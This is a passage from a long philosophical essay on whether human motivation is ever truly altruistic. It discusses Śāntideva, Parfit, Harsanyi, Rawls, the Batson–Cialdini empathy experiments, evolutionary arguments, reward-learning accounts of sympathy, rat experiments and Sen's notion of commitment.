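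A careful egoist can describe herself from the outside and remain an egoist. She can say that everyone has a reason to relieve his or her own pain, which is a general claim and doesn't treat anybody as unreal. The philosopher Jesse Kalin compared this to chess, where I can see that my opponent ought to put my king in check without wanting her to do it. The egoist can also push away a man who is standing on her foot without resenting him. Most people would resent him, so Nagel's argument has some force against them, but that is because they aren't consistent egoists. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel himself accepted that some reasons depend on whose interests are at stake.

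### Śāntideva's argument, premise by premise

The Buddhist monk Śāntideva had made a similar argument in verse in eighth-century India. Moore and Gottlieb quote the passage in *Can you be selfish without a self?*. Śāntideva is answering someone who won't protect others because their suffering doesn't hurt him. He replies that future suffering doesn't hurt the man now either, so by the same reasoning he has no cause to guard against it. The man can't say that he will be the one to suffer it, Śāntideva argues, because one being dies and another is born. He adds that if whoever is in pain should deal with it alone, the hand has no reason to protect the foot.

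Moore and Gottlieb set out the argument like this:

1. You have reason to avoid or lessen your own suffering.
2. If you and another being are not different, its suffering gives you as strong a reason to act as your own does.
3. You are not different from any other being.
4. So you have reason to avoid or lessen the suffering of all beings.

An egoist will accept premise 1. But Śāntideva supports premise 3 by denying that selves exist, and if there are no selves, it is unclear what "your own suffering" means. He could say instead that suffering is bad whoever has it, and that anyone who can prevent it has a reason to do so. That may be true, but it is almost the conclusion he is arguing for, and an egoist has no reason to grant it.

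Premises 2 and 3 depend on what "different" means. Two new copies of a novel are *qualitatively* identical because they are exactly alike, but not *numerically* identical, because there are two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who at 30 sets aside money for herself at 70. Sophia at 30 and Sophia at 70 may have little in common, but they are numerically the same person, so if all she wants is a comfortable old age, she is saving out of self-interest.

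If "not different" means alike in wanting not to suffer, premise 3 is true, but the egoist can reject premise 2, because a shared dislike of toothache doesn't make her neighbour's toothache hers. If "not different" means numerically identical, premise 2 is much easier to accept, but premise 3 seems false. The argument fails if it uses one meaning in premise 2 and the other in premise 3.

Śāntideva probably meant that you and your future self aren't one person, so you have no better reason to protect your future self than to protect the stranger. This is a stronger argument than claiming that you resemble the stranger or that you and she are one person, but it ignores the links between you and your future self. Your future self will remember today, carry out some of today's plans and keep roughly the same character, and none of that is true of the stranger. Similarly, the hand protects the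 foot because the same person feels the pain and moves the hand. Śāntideva needs to show that such links don't matter.

### Parfit on what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's continued existence consists in facts about their brain, their body, and chains of memory, intention and character, with no further fact, such as the existence of a soul. He compared persons to nations such as France, which exists, but not as something separate from its citizens and territory.

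To support this, Parfit imagined a series of operations. In the mildest, a surgeon replaces a few of your cells and changes a few of your memories. In the most extreme, nothing of your body or mind is left, and the person who wakes up is clearly somebody else. Somewhere in the middle, half of you remains. Will that person be you? It is hard to believe that replacing one more cell changes the answer from yes to no. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases the question is empty. You could know everything the surgeon did and still be unable to answer it, because there would be nothing left to find out.

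But if the person who wakes up will be in pain, whether you should dread that pain doesn't seem like an empty question. So Parfit thought that identity can't be what makes it rational to care about your future. He suggested that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R. An egoist might answer that unclear cases don't make the clear ones unimportant. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but we still have good reasons to treat children and adults differently.

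Even if Parfit is right, the implications for egoism depend on which of two views one accepts. On what Moore and Gottlieb call the Moderate View, relation R justifies some special concern for your future self, which should shrink as the connections weaken. An egoist can accept this, because she is strongly connected to herself tomorrow and hardly connected to a stranger at all. On the Extreme View, nothing justifies special concern for your own future. Śāntideva's argument needs the Extreme View, which Parfit thought one could reasonably accept or reject.

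On the Extreme View, you have no more reason to care about yourself in thirty years than about the stranger. That still doesn't commit you to caring about her, because you could satisfy the view by caring about both her and your future self, or by caring about neither and taking the 10 units now.

### Caring less about yourself

Dufner considers what follows if weaker ties to your future self give you less reason to care about it. She suggests, as an illustration, discounting benefits in the distant future by 20%. If the button gave you its 10 units several decades from now, they would be worth 8 to you today. That weakens the case for pressing, but an egoist gives no weight to the stranger's 20 units and will still press unless the discount removes the gain entirely.

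The discount can make an egoist more dangerous. Suppose pressing gives her the 10 units now and a certain penalty of 12 in old age. If she cares equally about all of her life, she won't press. With the 20% discount, the penalty counts for only 9.6, so she will. A large enough penalty would still stop her. In Dufner's own example, 100 units of future grief count as 80, which far outweighs one unit of happiness now.

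Dufner argues that the discount reduces the conflict between self-interest and morality. This is true of people who already give some weight to others. Suppose someone counts the stranger's suffering at 45% of her own, so the 20 units of harm count as 9 for her. She would press for 10 units today but not for 10 units in old age, which the discount reduces to 8. But the discount did not produce her concern for the stranger, which she already had.

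Dufner also questions the separation between people. Our friends and families help make us who we are, so we might think of them as "other selves", a phrase that goes back to Aristotle. On this view, Smith has a reason to keep contributing to his group even if he could secretly stop and keep the benefits, because betraying people who shaped his desires would be something like betraying himself. This may explain why it seems odd to plot against your brother for furniture you will inherit in decades. But an enemy can shape a person's desires as much as a friend can, and the stranger at the other end of the button has had no part in shaping yours.

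Parfit reported that his own view made him care less about the rest of his life and more about other people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists expanding one's sense of self among several ways of widening concern, but asks whether such methods actually make people care more. The evidence is mixed. In 2013 Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols found that people who expected to change more over time gave more to charity, including when the researchers had prompted them to expect it. In 2018 Nichols and colleagues reported that Tibetan Buddhist monastics, whose tradition denies that there is a lasting self, feared death more than the other groups they studied. Despite a lifetime of studying Śāntideva's conclusion, the monastics were also less willing to give up some of their own life to let a stranger live longer.

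### If there is only one subject

Some philosophers have defended what Śāntideva's premise 3 seems to claim when taken literally. In *I Am You* (2004), Daniel Kolak argued that none of the differences we use to tell people apart, such as their bodies and memories, shows that there is more than one subject of experience. Arnold Zuboff argued in 1990 that what makes an experience yours is that it feels immediate, as if it were happening here and to you. All experiences feel like that to whoever has them, so he concluded that they are all yours. He also pointed out that on the ordinary view you were extremely lucky to be born, since a different sperm in any generation would have prevented it, whereas if every conscious being is you, no luck was needed. This second argument is not very persuasive on its own, because a lottery winner was also lucky but shouldn't conclude that every ticket won.

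If the one-subject view is true, you gain 10 units and lose 20 by pressing the button. Anyone who believed this and cared about her own welfare wouldn't press it, but it isn't obvious whether we should call that altruism. Batson thought that without a distinction between self and other, there is none between altruism and egoism. May defines an altruistic desire as a desire to benefit someone the agent represents as distinct from herself. On that definition, someone who holds back only because "that pain will be mine" is as self-interested as Sophia with her savings. We could test whether this is her only reason by persuading her that the view is false. If she still doesn't press the button, she probably had another reason all along.

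The one-subject view would also give the stranger less protection than it seems to. People accept the dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later, and a believer could accept the stranger's pain in the same way. If the harm were 9 units instead of 20, she would come out 1 unit ahead by pressing, so she would press.

Pain next year worries you partly because you can imagine dreading it, living through it and remembering it afterwards. Even if the stranger's pain is yours in Kolak's sense, no memory or anticipation links it to your life as the presser. If those links are what matter, as Parfit argues, you could accept that you are the stranger and still not see why her pain should trouble you.

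### An equal chance of being the stranger

The economist John Harsanyi needed no unusual theory of the self. In papers published in 1953 and 1955, he proposed that a person makes an impartial judgement when she chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the button case, two people are affected, so pressing is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5.

Not pressing is worth 0, so a self-interested chooser who really faced these odds would decline. She would press if the stranger would lose less than 10. The calculation assumes that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss. The example stipulates this, but such comparisons are rarely easy in real life.

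The obvious objection is that you know who you are. Your chance of being the stranger is zero, and pressing is worth 10 to you. Selfishness gives you no reason to choose as if you might be the stranger, and you would do so only if you already wanted to be impartial. The objection doesn't apply when the doubt is real, as it was for the person who might be Omega in the middle of a prediction, and as it could be for an agent that someone has copied. But once the doubt is settled in your favour, you lose your selfish reason to be impartial, much as the hitchhiker lost her selfish reason to pay when she reached town.

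Harsanyi could accept this, because he wasn't trying to convert egoists. He distinguished a person's ordinary preferences, which may favour herself, from the "ethical" preferences she has when she makes herself think impersonally. The equal-chance device describes her ethical preferences but doesn't imply that she will act on them.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used a similar device to choose principles for the basic institutions of a society. His imaginary choosers care about their own prospects, but behind a "veil of ignorance" they know neither their place in society nor the odds of having any particular place. Rawls argued that they would therefore choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. If we apply that rule to the button as an illustration, they would refuse to press it even if it took only 1 unit from the stranger, because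 the worst result would be −1 instead of 0. Harsanyi's chooser would press it, because the expected result is half of 10 minus half of 1, or 4.5.

Rawls saw that self-interest behind the veil of ignorance has much the same effect as benevolence, since each chooser has to consider every position she might occupy. But this effect depends on the veil, and real people know their own positions. Rawls thought they need a sense of justice to keep to the principles chosen behind the veil.

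### Feeling at one with someone

Perhaps people blur the line between themselves and others without any philosophical argument. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues suggested in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) that this explains Batson's results. They argued that when we take another person's perspective, we come to see part of ourselves in that person, so helping her is not selfless.

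In their first study, 90 students each imagined that a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They chose how much they would help, from doing nothing to offering a rent-free home. To measure "oneness", the researchers asked them which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best showed the relationship, and how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. The table gives the average scores.

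| Person evicted | Help offered (0 to 8.3) | Empathic concern (1 to 7) | Oneness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-stranger | 1.20 | 3.04 | 1.52 |
| Acquaintance | 4.13 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| Good friend | 6.63 | 4.21 | 4.52 |
| Close relative | 6.89 | 4.50 | 4.57 |

Empathic concern no longer significantly predicted helping once the researchers took oneness into account. Oneness accounted for 30% of the variation in helping that nothing else explained, and empathic concern for less than half of 1%. The same pattern appeared in a study about taking in orphaned children, in a third study with 263 students, and among those who had thought only about near-strangers.

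In the table, students felt about as sorry for an acquaintance as for a brother or sister, but were more willing to have the brother or sister to stay. This suggests a more ordinary explanation than oneness. Students may trust relatives more or feel they owe them more, and people also tend to say "we" about their families. The researchers measured oneness without varying it separately from closeness, so they can't show that it caused the offers of help. The students also didn't have to act on their offers.

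Batson and colleagues replied in the same year, criticising these methods and running two experiments designed to avoid the problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the role of empathic concern was clear in these experiments. In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997) answered that Batson's team hadn't measured the alternatives properly, and that empathic concern leads to superficial helping at best. In *The Effects of Perspective Taking on Motivations for Helping*, Maner, Luce and colleagues (2002) used Batson's own kind of perspective-taking instructions and again found that the link between empathic concern and helping disappeared once they allowed for oneness and negative feelings.

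Even if Cialdini's side is right about the statistics, egoism doesn't follow. Someone who picks two overlapping circles may mean that she and her friend are close, alike, or often together, but surely not that they are numerically one person. If your friend stubs her toe, you may wince, but you don't feel a pain in your own toe. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that the merging is "conceptual, not physical", and they therefore call such helping "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic.

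May (2011), in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, considers whether any version of the merging claim would make the helper self-interested. If she believed that she existed in two bodies, she would be helping herself, but that would be a delusion, and we have no reason to think that sympathy causes it. If she had only a blurred idea of who is who, it would be hard to explain how she manages to help, because she has to know that the person in need is someone other than herself. And if her ultimate desire is even partly for that other person's good, it is at least partly altruistic. Seeing some of her own traits in the other person would not make her self-interested either, because two people can share traits and still be distinct, and each can want the other to be happy.

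Sympathy may not come from likeness to oneself. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson suggests that our concern for strangers extends the parental instinct. If so, we should feel most sympathy for those who resemble children in need of care. In 2005, Batson and colleagues found that students felt more sympathy for an injured child or puppy than for an injured student, who was much more like them.

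*Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* offers a more believable account of merging, in which the helper thinks of herself and the other person as "we". She knows that they are two people and wants the other to do well, which makes her altruistic as an individual. But she wants this because the other's welfare is part of "our" welfare, so the paper calls her egoistic at the level of the group. If sympathy works this way, it protects a stranger only from people who see her as one of their group, and others may still harm her.

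## Whether a value learned or evolved through self-benefit is still self-interested

Batson's suggestion that sympathy for strangers extends the parental instinct gives egoists another argument. The parental instinct exists because it helped parents spread their genes, so perhaps it is selfish, along with anything that grew out of it.

A value learned or evolved through self-benefit need not be self-interested, because where a desire comes from is different from what it is a desire for. Parents who looked after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which may explain why most parents now want their children to do well. But they don't want this for the sake of their genes, which most parents in history had never heard of. A mother who learned that the hospital had sent her home with the wrong baby five years earlier would probably go on loving the child she had raised.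 Sexual desire also exists because it led to children, but couples who use contraception don't feel that doing so stops them from getting what they want.

Spreading your genes isn't the same as doing well yourself. A father who drowns while saving three of his children may leave more descendants than one who stays on the bank, even though he is worse off himself.

An evolutionary origin doesn't make a desire egoistic. It doesn't make the desire altruistic either, because evolution could have led parents to look after their children by making neglect painful to the parents. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson argued that evolution probably didn't rely on pain and pleasure alone to motivate this care.

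### Would evolution have made parents altruists?

Sober and Wilson considered three kinds of parent that natural selection might have produced: altruists, hedonists who feel good when their children do well and bad when they don't, and parents with both motives. Which kind evolved would depend on which was available in the ancestral population, how reliably each looked after its children, and how much energy each kind of mind took to build and run. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that altruism was less available or took more energy, so they based their argument on reliability.

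In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) describes what each kind of parent would need in order to act. He divides the hedonistic parents into those who want to prevent future pain and those who want to end pain they already feel.

| Parent | Ultimate desire | Feeling required | Extra belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | To do what helps her child most | None | None |
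| Hedonist preventing future pain | Pleasure and freedom from pain | None yet | "If I don't help, I will feel bad" |
| Hedonist ending present pain | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Pain at her child's need | "If I help, this pain will stop" |

Sober and Wilson's first two arguments rest on the earlier worry that the parent in the last row might feel too little pain at her child's need, or none. Her pleasure at seeing her child do well also has to exceed the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream, or she may choose the ice cream. Stich replies that evolution often relies on feelings like these. For fear to work, a tiger on the path has to frighten you much more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run away, and evolution made fear work that way. The philosopher Edouard Machery pointed out that an altruist's desires need some adjustment too, because her desire to help her child has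 to be stronger than her other ultimate desires.

Sober and Wilson's third argument is that two motives are more reliable than one. If each of two independent motives led to care nine times out of ten, a parent with both would fail her child only once in a hundred. But backups have drawbacks and often don't evolve. People have only one heart and one liver, for example, and die if either fails. Stich objects that Sober and Wilson never show that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks.

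He takes their fourth argument much more seriously. Suppose a parent rocks a baby with colic all night and feels worse at dawn than at midnight. If she was rocking the baby only to feel better, she now has evidence that it doesn't work, and she may be less inclined to do it tomorrow. She could decide that she had merely chosen the wrong way to help. But if she stopped believing that helping makes her feel better, she would have no reason to look after the baby at all. An altruistic parent would still have a reason, because her concern for the baby doesn't depend on that belief.

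Stich calls this a powerful argument but thinks a hedonist could answer it. The mind seems to contain representations that work like beliefs in some ways but hardly respond to evidence. If Noam Chomsky is right, people speak according to grammatical rules they can't consciously inspect, and believing a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they speak. Perhaps "if I don't help, I will feel bad" is fixed in parents' minds in the same way. The desire to help would still be instrumental, but contrary experience would not remove it, and natural selection would not favor altruists over hedonists.

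This shows that Sober and Wilson haven't proved their case, which is all Stich claims. But his reply seems to work less well for a hedonistic parent with a fixed belief that helping will stop her pain, because she can still believe that a sedative would stop it with less effort. This problem doesn't arise if her fixed belief is that she will feel bad unless she helps, but then she would keep helping whatever she learned about her own feelings. In practice, it would be very hard to tell her from an altruist, and her child would have little reason to care about the difference.

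In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, the philosopher Armin Schulz (2011) argued that Sober and Wilson's case was still compelling. He later offered another argument, based on mental effort. Each time someone needs help, an egoist has to work out whether helping will benefit her, while someone who simply wants others to do well can decide faster and with less attention. But Schulz accepted that the pressure to save mental effort could also produce animals that help by reflex, without any desire for another's welfare.

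Stich argues in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2016) that altruism could exist in some or all human groups without a purely evolutionary explanation. Even if Sober and Wilson are right about parents, they have shown only that people care directly about their own children. That concern would protect the stranger in the button case only if it extended beyond the family.

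### Altruism with a selfish source

Schulz and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini think a desire's history matters, but they don't conclude that a desire with a selfish history is egoistic. In a 2019 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they classify desires for others' welfare by how they arose as well as by what they are for.

On one account, a process that produces desires is egoistic if it evolved only because it increased the fitness of the organism that had it. The main example is learning from reward, which even sea slugs can do. A process is altruistic if it evolved even though it benefited others and harmed the organism. The main example is an innate desire for unrelated members of one's group to do well. Some desires arise by accident and count as neutral.

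Piccinini and Schulz call a desire for another's welfare classical altruism if it comes from an altruistic or neutral process, and non-classical altruism if it comes from an egoistic one.

| Desire | Source | Ultimate? | Type of altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an unrelated member of her group to be safe | Innate, despite lowering her fitness | Yes | Classical |
| For an injured stray cat to recover | An accidental by-product of other motives | Yes | Classical |
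| For her classmates to be happy | Rewards for kindness in childhood | Yes | Non-classical |
| For her tenant to get over the flu | Reasoning that a healthy tenant can pay the rent | No | Non-classical |

By this classification, a mother's innate love for her own child would probably be non-classical, since it increases the number of her descendants.

The classification puts the last two women together, although they would behave differently at the button. The landlady has no reason to spare her tenant once he has moved out. The other woman might spare a classmate she will never see again, because she wants her classmates to be happy and expects nothing in return. Knowing whether a desire is ultimate is more useful than knowing its source for predicting what someone will do when she has nothing to gain. But the source may affect how long the desire lasts, because a desire learned through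 rewards might fade when the rewards stop.

### Wanting the reward, or wanting what came before it

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory of how this kind of learning works. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, which means that it learns to repeat whatever leads to a certain signal. He defines three terms:

- A reward is the signal itself, which can be positive or negative. Cheese isn't a reward, but eating cheese causes rewards in the brain of a hungry mouse.
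- An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that sends out rewards. Byrnes thinks that humans probably have dozens of these.
- A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward, and that now seems good as an end in itself.

The reward function is the rule that determines when the signal comes.

Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she comforts her little brother, and the praise causes rewards in her brain. Does she want her brother to feel better, or just the reward? On Byrnes's account, she could come to want any of the things she was thinking about just before the reward, which might include her brother cheering up, her mother watching, or what a good sister she was. If these always go together, we would have to see what she does when her brother is crying and nobody else will ever know to find out which she wants. If she comforts him and isn't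 hoping to gain anything by it, she wants him to feel better for his own sake, even though praise taught her to.

She could also learn about the signal and come to want the signal itself, as some drug users perhaps do. But people can know that something would produce the signal without wanting it. Yudkowsky, for example, knew that the pill simulating scientific discovery would make him happy, but he did not want to take it.

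However, Byrnes also thinks that a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward, because the brain never stops learning. This is similar to LaFollette's claim that people keep helping only if it satisfies what they see as their self-interest. But the girl doesn't have to see anything as her self-interest, or even know that her brain produces rewards. Her desire causally depends on rewards, but that doesn't make it instrumental, just as she doesn't love her brother for the sake of her brain even though a brain injury might end that love.

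Her brother may not care about this distinction if she stops comforting him when the praise stops. People often keep caring about others when nobody praises them for it, so if Byrnes is right, something else must be rewarding them.

### Why another person's pain might hurt

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that some empathy is a by-product of how the brain learns to predict reward. The brain can't try out every situation to see how good or bad it is, so it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward in a new situation from rewards in similar ones. Whether two situations count as similar depends on how the brain represents them. It probably uses many of the same concepts for "I am hit" and "he is hit", because a separate set of concepts for oneself would take at least twice as much storage and twice as much experience to learn.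 The reward model will therefore predict something bad when somebody else is hit, even if it has learned only from the person's own pain.

Millidge thinks evolution strengthened this basic empathy in some cases, such as parenting, and weakened it in others, such as dealings with rivals. He points out that people feel more for members of their own group and for species more closely related to humans, as you would expect if empathy depended on similarity. But you would expect much the same if sympathy had evolved specifically for relatives and allies, so this evidence doesn't strongly favour his theory.

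Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the brain would soon learn to tell the two situations apart. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but one bite is enough to change her mind. Similarly, you might at first confuse eating tofu with watching your friend Ahmed eat it. But when Ahmed eats, you taste nothing and stay hungry, so your brain learns that his meals don't bring you the reward that your own do.

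A small calculation shows why the confusion shouldn't last. Suppose your reward model predicts how bad a punch will be by adding a number *a* if someone is punched and another number *b* if that person is you. You have been punched, each time with a value of −10, but have never seen anyone else punched. Any two numbers that add up to −10 fit your experience, so your brain might have settled on −5 for each. The first time you see Ahmed punched, the model predicts −5 and you wince. But the punch doesn't hurt you, so if you have no other source of bad feeling, its true value for you is 0. Only *a* = 0 and *b* = −10 fit both cases. Once your brain has learned these numbers, seeing Ahmed punched no longer bothers you.

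Byrnes accepts that even after this learning, thinking about Ahmed's happiness will always activate some of the same neurons as being happy yourself. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that seeing someone punched in the stomach therefore produces a weak, involuntary echo of the cringe you would feel if you were punched. The echo alone isn't concern, because if you envy someone, noticing his happiness makes you unhappy, and if you hate him, noticing his pain may please you. Byrnes thinks all these reactions use the same kind of echo, so evolution must have added something that determines which reaction you have.

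When Byrnes raised the problem of unlearning in the comments on Millidge's post, Millidge agreed that people lose a lot of empathy with experience. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, then supply a real reward or punishment. This concedes much of Byrnes's point, because the check would be an extra mechanism of the kind Byrnes says is necessary. They still disagree about how much empathy would exist without such a mechanism, but Byrnes seems right that spillover from one's own pain couldn't sustain much concern by itself.

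One of Byrnes's readers suggested an exception for very social animals. If your welfare depends on the welfare of those around you, your brain would be correct to treat their pain as bad news. Byrnes answered that people don't keep other childhood habits once they stop being useful. He avoided driving as a child because it was illegal and dangerous for him, then started without hesitation when he was old enough. Even if the reader is right, the exception wouldn't cover the stranger in the secret button case, because her pain doesn't predict anything bad for you.

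### Sympathy reward

Byrnes proposes that humans have an innate circuit that makes other people's feelings rewarding or unpleasant. He calls one part of its output "sympathy reward", which is positive when someone you like or admire seems happy and negative when she seems to be suffering. If the circuit classes someone as an enemy, her suffering feels good instead. Byrnes describes the groups of neurons involved as hypothetical.

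If he is right, that would explain why people don't unlearn sympathy. In the punching example, your brain learned to ignore Ahmed's pain because no real punishment followed. With sympathy reward, seeing Ahmed in pain is itself a punishment, so the prediction of punishment comes true.

The circuit also has to respond to people you can't see, or you could forget a friend's troubles by leaving the room. Byrnes compares this to knowing a big spider is somewhere nearby. If only the sight of a spider caused a negative reward, you would learn to solve the problem by closing your eyes. He thinks the brain avoids this by letting learned predictions affect the reward, so just thinking about the spider is unpleasant. For the same reason, it can hurt to think about a friend who is suffering in another country.

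Sympathy reward depends on how your friend seems to you, so if her distress feels unpleasant, you can end that feeling by helping her or by changing how she seems. Both bring relief, and your brain can learn either. Byrnes notes that you can stop feeling sympathy without helping by ignoring someone, by seeing her as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or by persuading yourself that she is fine. He suspects that people do all of these without admitting it to themselves, because they are motivated to believe whatever makes them feel better.

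He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is "approval reward", the pleasure of imagining that others think well of you. Anxiety can also keep your attention on a problem, and love may be another reason not to turn away. This would fit the experiments on avoiding information, in which a large minority of people looked away, though those experiments didn't test for the circuit.

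Sympathy reward can also lead people to help in ways the other person doesn't want. If you care only about how your friend feels, you have some reason to put her in Nozick's experience machine against her will. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops us.

Learning sympathy through reward doesn't make it egoistic. By Byrnes's definitions, the reward teaches you, and you may learn to want your friend to be well. If so, ignoring her doesn't get you what you want, even if it makes you feel better. But the same circuit can also teach you to want to avoid unpleasant thoughts about her, and that desire is self-interested. Most people probably have both desires.

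### Rats that avoid hurting other rats

Rats also seem to dislike hurting each other. In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church found that rats pressed a food lever less often when another rat nearby was getting shocks, but they soon got used to it. Millidge's claim that rats won't pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock is therefore too strong.

In a more detailed study published in 2020, Julen Hernandez-Lallement, Valeria Gazzola, Christian Keysers and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that gave the same amount of food, then made each rat's preferred lever also shock the feet of a rat next door. On average, the rats then used that lever less, whether they were male or female and whether or not they knew their neighbour, although some changed much more than others. They still avoided the harmful lever when it gave twice as much food as the harmless one, but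 not when it gave three times as much.

The researchers then used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in pain. The rats became less reluctant to shock their neighbours, though they could still adapt their behaviour in other ways. The year before, the same laboratory had found neurons in this region that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat in pain. These results suggest that rats avoid harming others partly by using some of the brain machinery that handles their own pain.

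This fits Millidge's theory, as does the finding that rats avoided the harmful lever more if they had experienced shocks themselves. But Byrnes also thinks that the brain represents one's own pain and other people's in overlapping ways, so neither result shows which theory is right. Church's rats may have got used to another rat's shocks because they learned that its pain didn't hurt them, as Byrnes would predict if they had no sympathy reward. Or they may have learned not to pay attention, as Byrnes suspects he would if he saw people punched every day.

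The experiments also don't show whether a rat wants its neighbour to be safe. Shocked rats squeal, and a rat can avoid the noise by using the other lever. In 1963 J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley found that rats would press a bar to turn off recorded squeals, but would also press it to turn off white noise. A rat might therefore avoid the harmful lever only because it dislikes the noise. To rule this out, experimenters would have to let the rat escape the squeals without giving up the food, much as Batson let some of the students watching Elaine leave the room.

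## Motives that are mixed, or neither egoistic nor altruistic

If researchers could show that a woman leaves the secret button alone without expecting to gain or avoid anything by it, egoism would be false, but she still might not care about the stranger. She might think that pressing it is wrong or that people like her don't do such things, or she might be acting out of habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have hardly begun to rule out these explanations. The difference matters to the stranger, because someone who holds back only out of principle or custom might still do harm when the principle permits it or the custom demands it.

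### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) argued that economists were wrong to explain all behaviour by self-interest. He separated two ways in which other people's troubles can affect what we do. If it makes you sick to know that someone is torturing prisoners, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. He first defined commitment as choosing something that you believe will leave you worse off than another option you had.

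Suppose pressing the button would benefit you by 10 units, but the thought of the stranger's pain would cause you 12 units of distress. Pressing it would leave you 2 units worse off overall, and if you hold back for that reason, you are acting on sympathy. If the distress would be only 3 units, pressing would leave you 7 units better off, so holding back takes commitment.

Sometimes the committed choice is also the best one for you. Sen therefore widened his definition to include such choices, provided that your own welfare isn't your reason for making them. His test was whether you would have chosen the same thing if you had expected it not to be best for you. Someone who holds back when the distress is 12 units, and would also have held back if it were 3, is committed in this wider sense.

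Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain, so she may help them for the sake of her own utility. He didn't think that everyone who feels sympathy helps for this reason. Peacock (2019) explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that an act is based on sympathy in Sen's sense only if the person wouldn't have done it without the prospect of feeling better.

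That test is harder to apply than it looks, because you could stop getting comfort from somebody's welfare in two ways. A drug might numb your feelings about your daughter while you still wanted her to be well. Or you might stop loving her, in which case her recovery would no longer comfort you and you might no longer help her. The second case wouldn't show that you had been helping her for the comfort, because both the comfort and the help came from your love. To tell whether you help for the comfort, we have to remove the comfort and leave the concern, which may not be possible in practice.

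Commitment is not the same as altruism either. Someone who treats the stranger's welfare as a separate concern from her own can be committed, and so can someone who spares the stranger to obey God. Peacock points out that in the second case helping is a means to a further goal, even though that goal isn't the helper's own welfare.

Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, went further and argued that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. One objection is that anyone who pursues another person's goal seems to have made it her own. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, answer that some goals are shared, and that a shared goal isn't just a set of individual ones. But Sen can argue against egoism without claiming that people act on anything beyond their own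 goals, because a goal of mine can be for somebody else's good.

### Acting on principle

Batson used the word "principlism" for motivation whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness or the greatest good for the greatest number. He said he knew of no clear evidence for or against people having such ultimate goals. The students who took Elaine's shocks might therefore have been doing what they thought was right.

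We can separate the two motives by considering cases in which acting on the principle would not be best for the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who thinks that her adult son would benefit from her advice but keeps quiet because it isn't her place to interfere. If she cared only about his welfare, she would speak. Similarly, suppose we changed the button case so that pressing the button spares the stranger 20 units of pain but breaks a promise you made to somebody else. A person motivated only by keeping her promises would not press it, while a person who cares only about the stranger would.

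Batson and his colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind in 1995. They told students about a very ill child on a waiting list for treatment. Students who had imagined how she felt were more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. They weren't acting on a principle of fairness, but they could still have been following some other rule, such as "help the person in front of you".

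Kant imagined a man who used to enjoy helping people but is now so overcome by his own grief that he no longer feels anything for them. He makes himself help anyway because it is his duty, and Kant thought that only then did his conduct have genuine moral worth. Evidence for the motive of duty would therefore come from people who keep helping after their sympathy has gone. They would have to say why they helped, though, because they might still want others to do well without feeling much about it.

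Commitment to the utilitarian principle is the hardest to tell apart from altruism, since following the principle usually means doing what a person who cared about everyone would do. One could try to separate the two motives by persuading people who follow the principle that it is false. Someone who spared the stranger only to uphold the principle should then no longer have that reason to do so, while someone who wanted the stranger to be safe should still have hers.

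### Because it is not done

Most of the rules people live by concern small matters, such as who speaks first, what to wear to a funeral and whether to take the last biscuit. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) propose that people have an innate system that picks up the norms around them and then gives them an ultimate desire to comply. If so, you might leave the button alone simply because people in your community don't hurt strangers for money.

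According to Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, someone who has internalised a norm responds less to rewards and punishments than she would with a rule she hadn't internalised. This is the usual sign of internalisation, and it helps to distinguish her from an egoist but not from an altruist, who would also hold back even if she got no reward for it.

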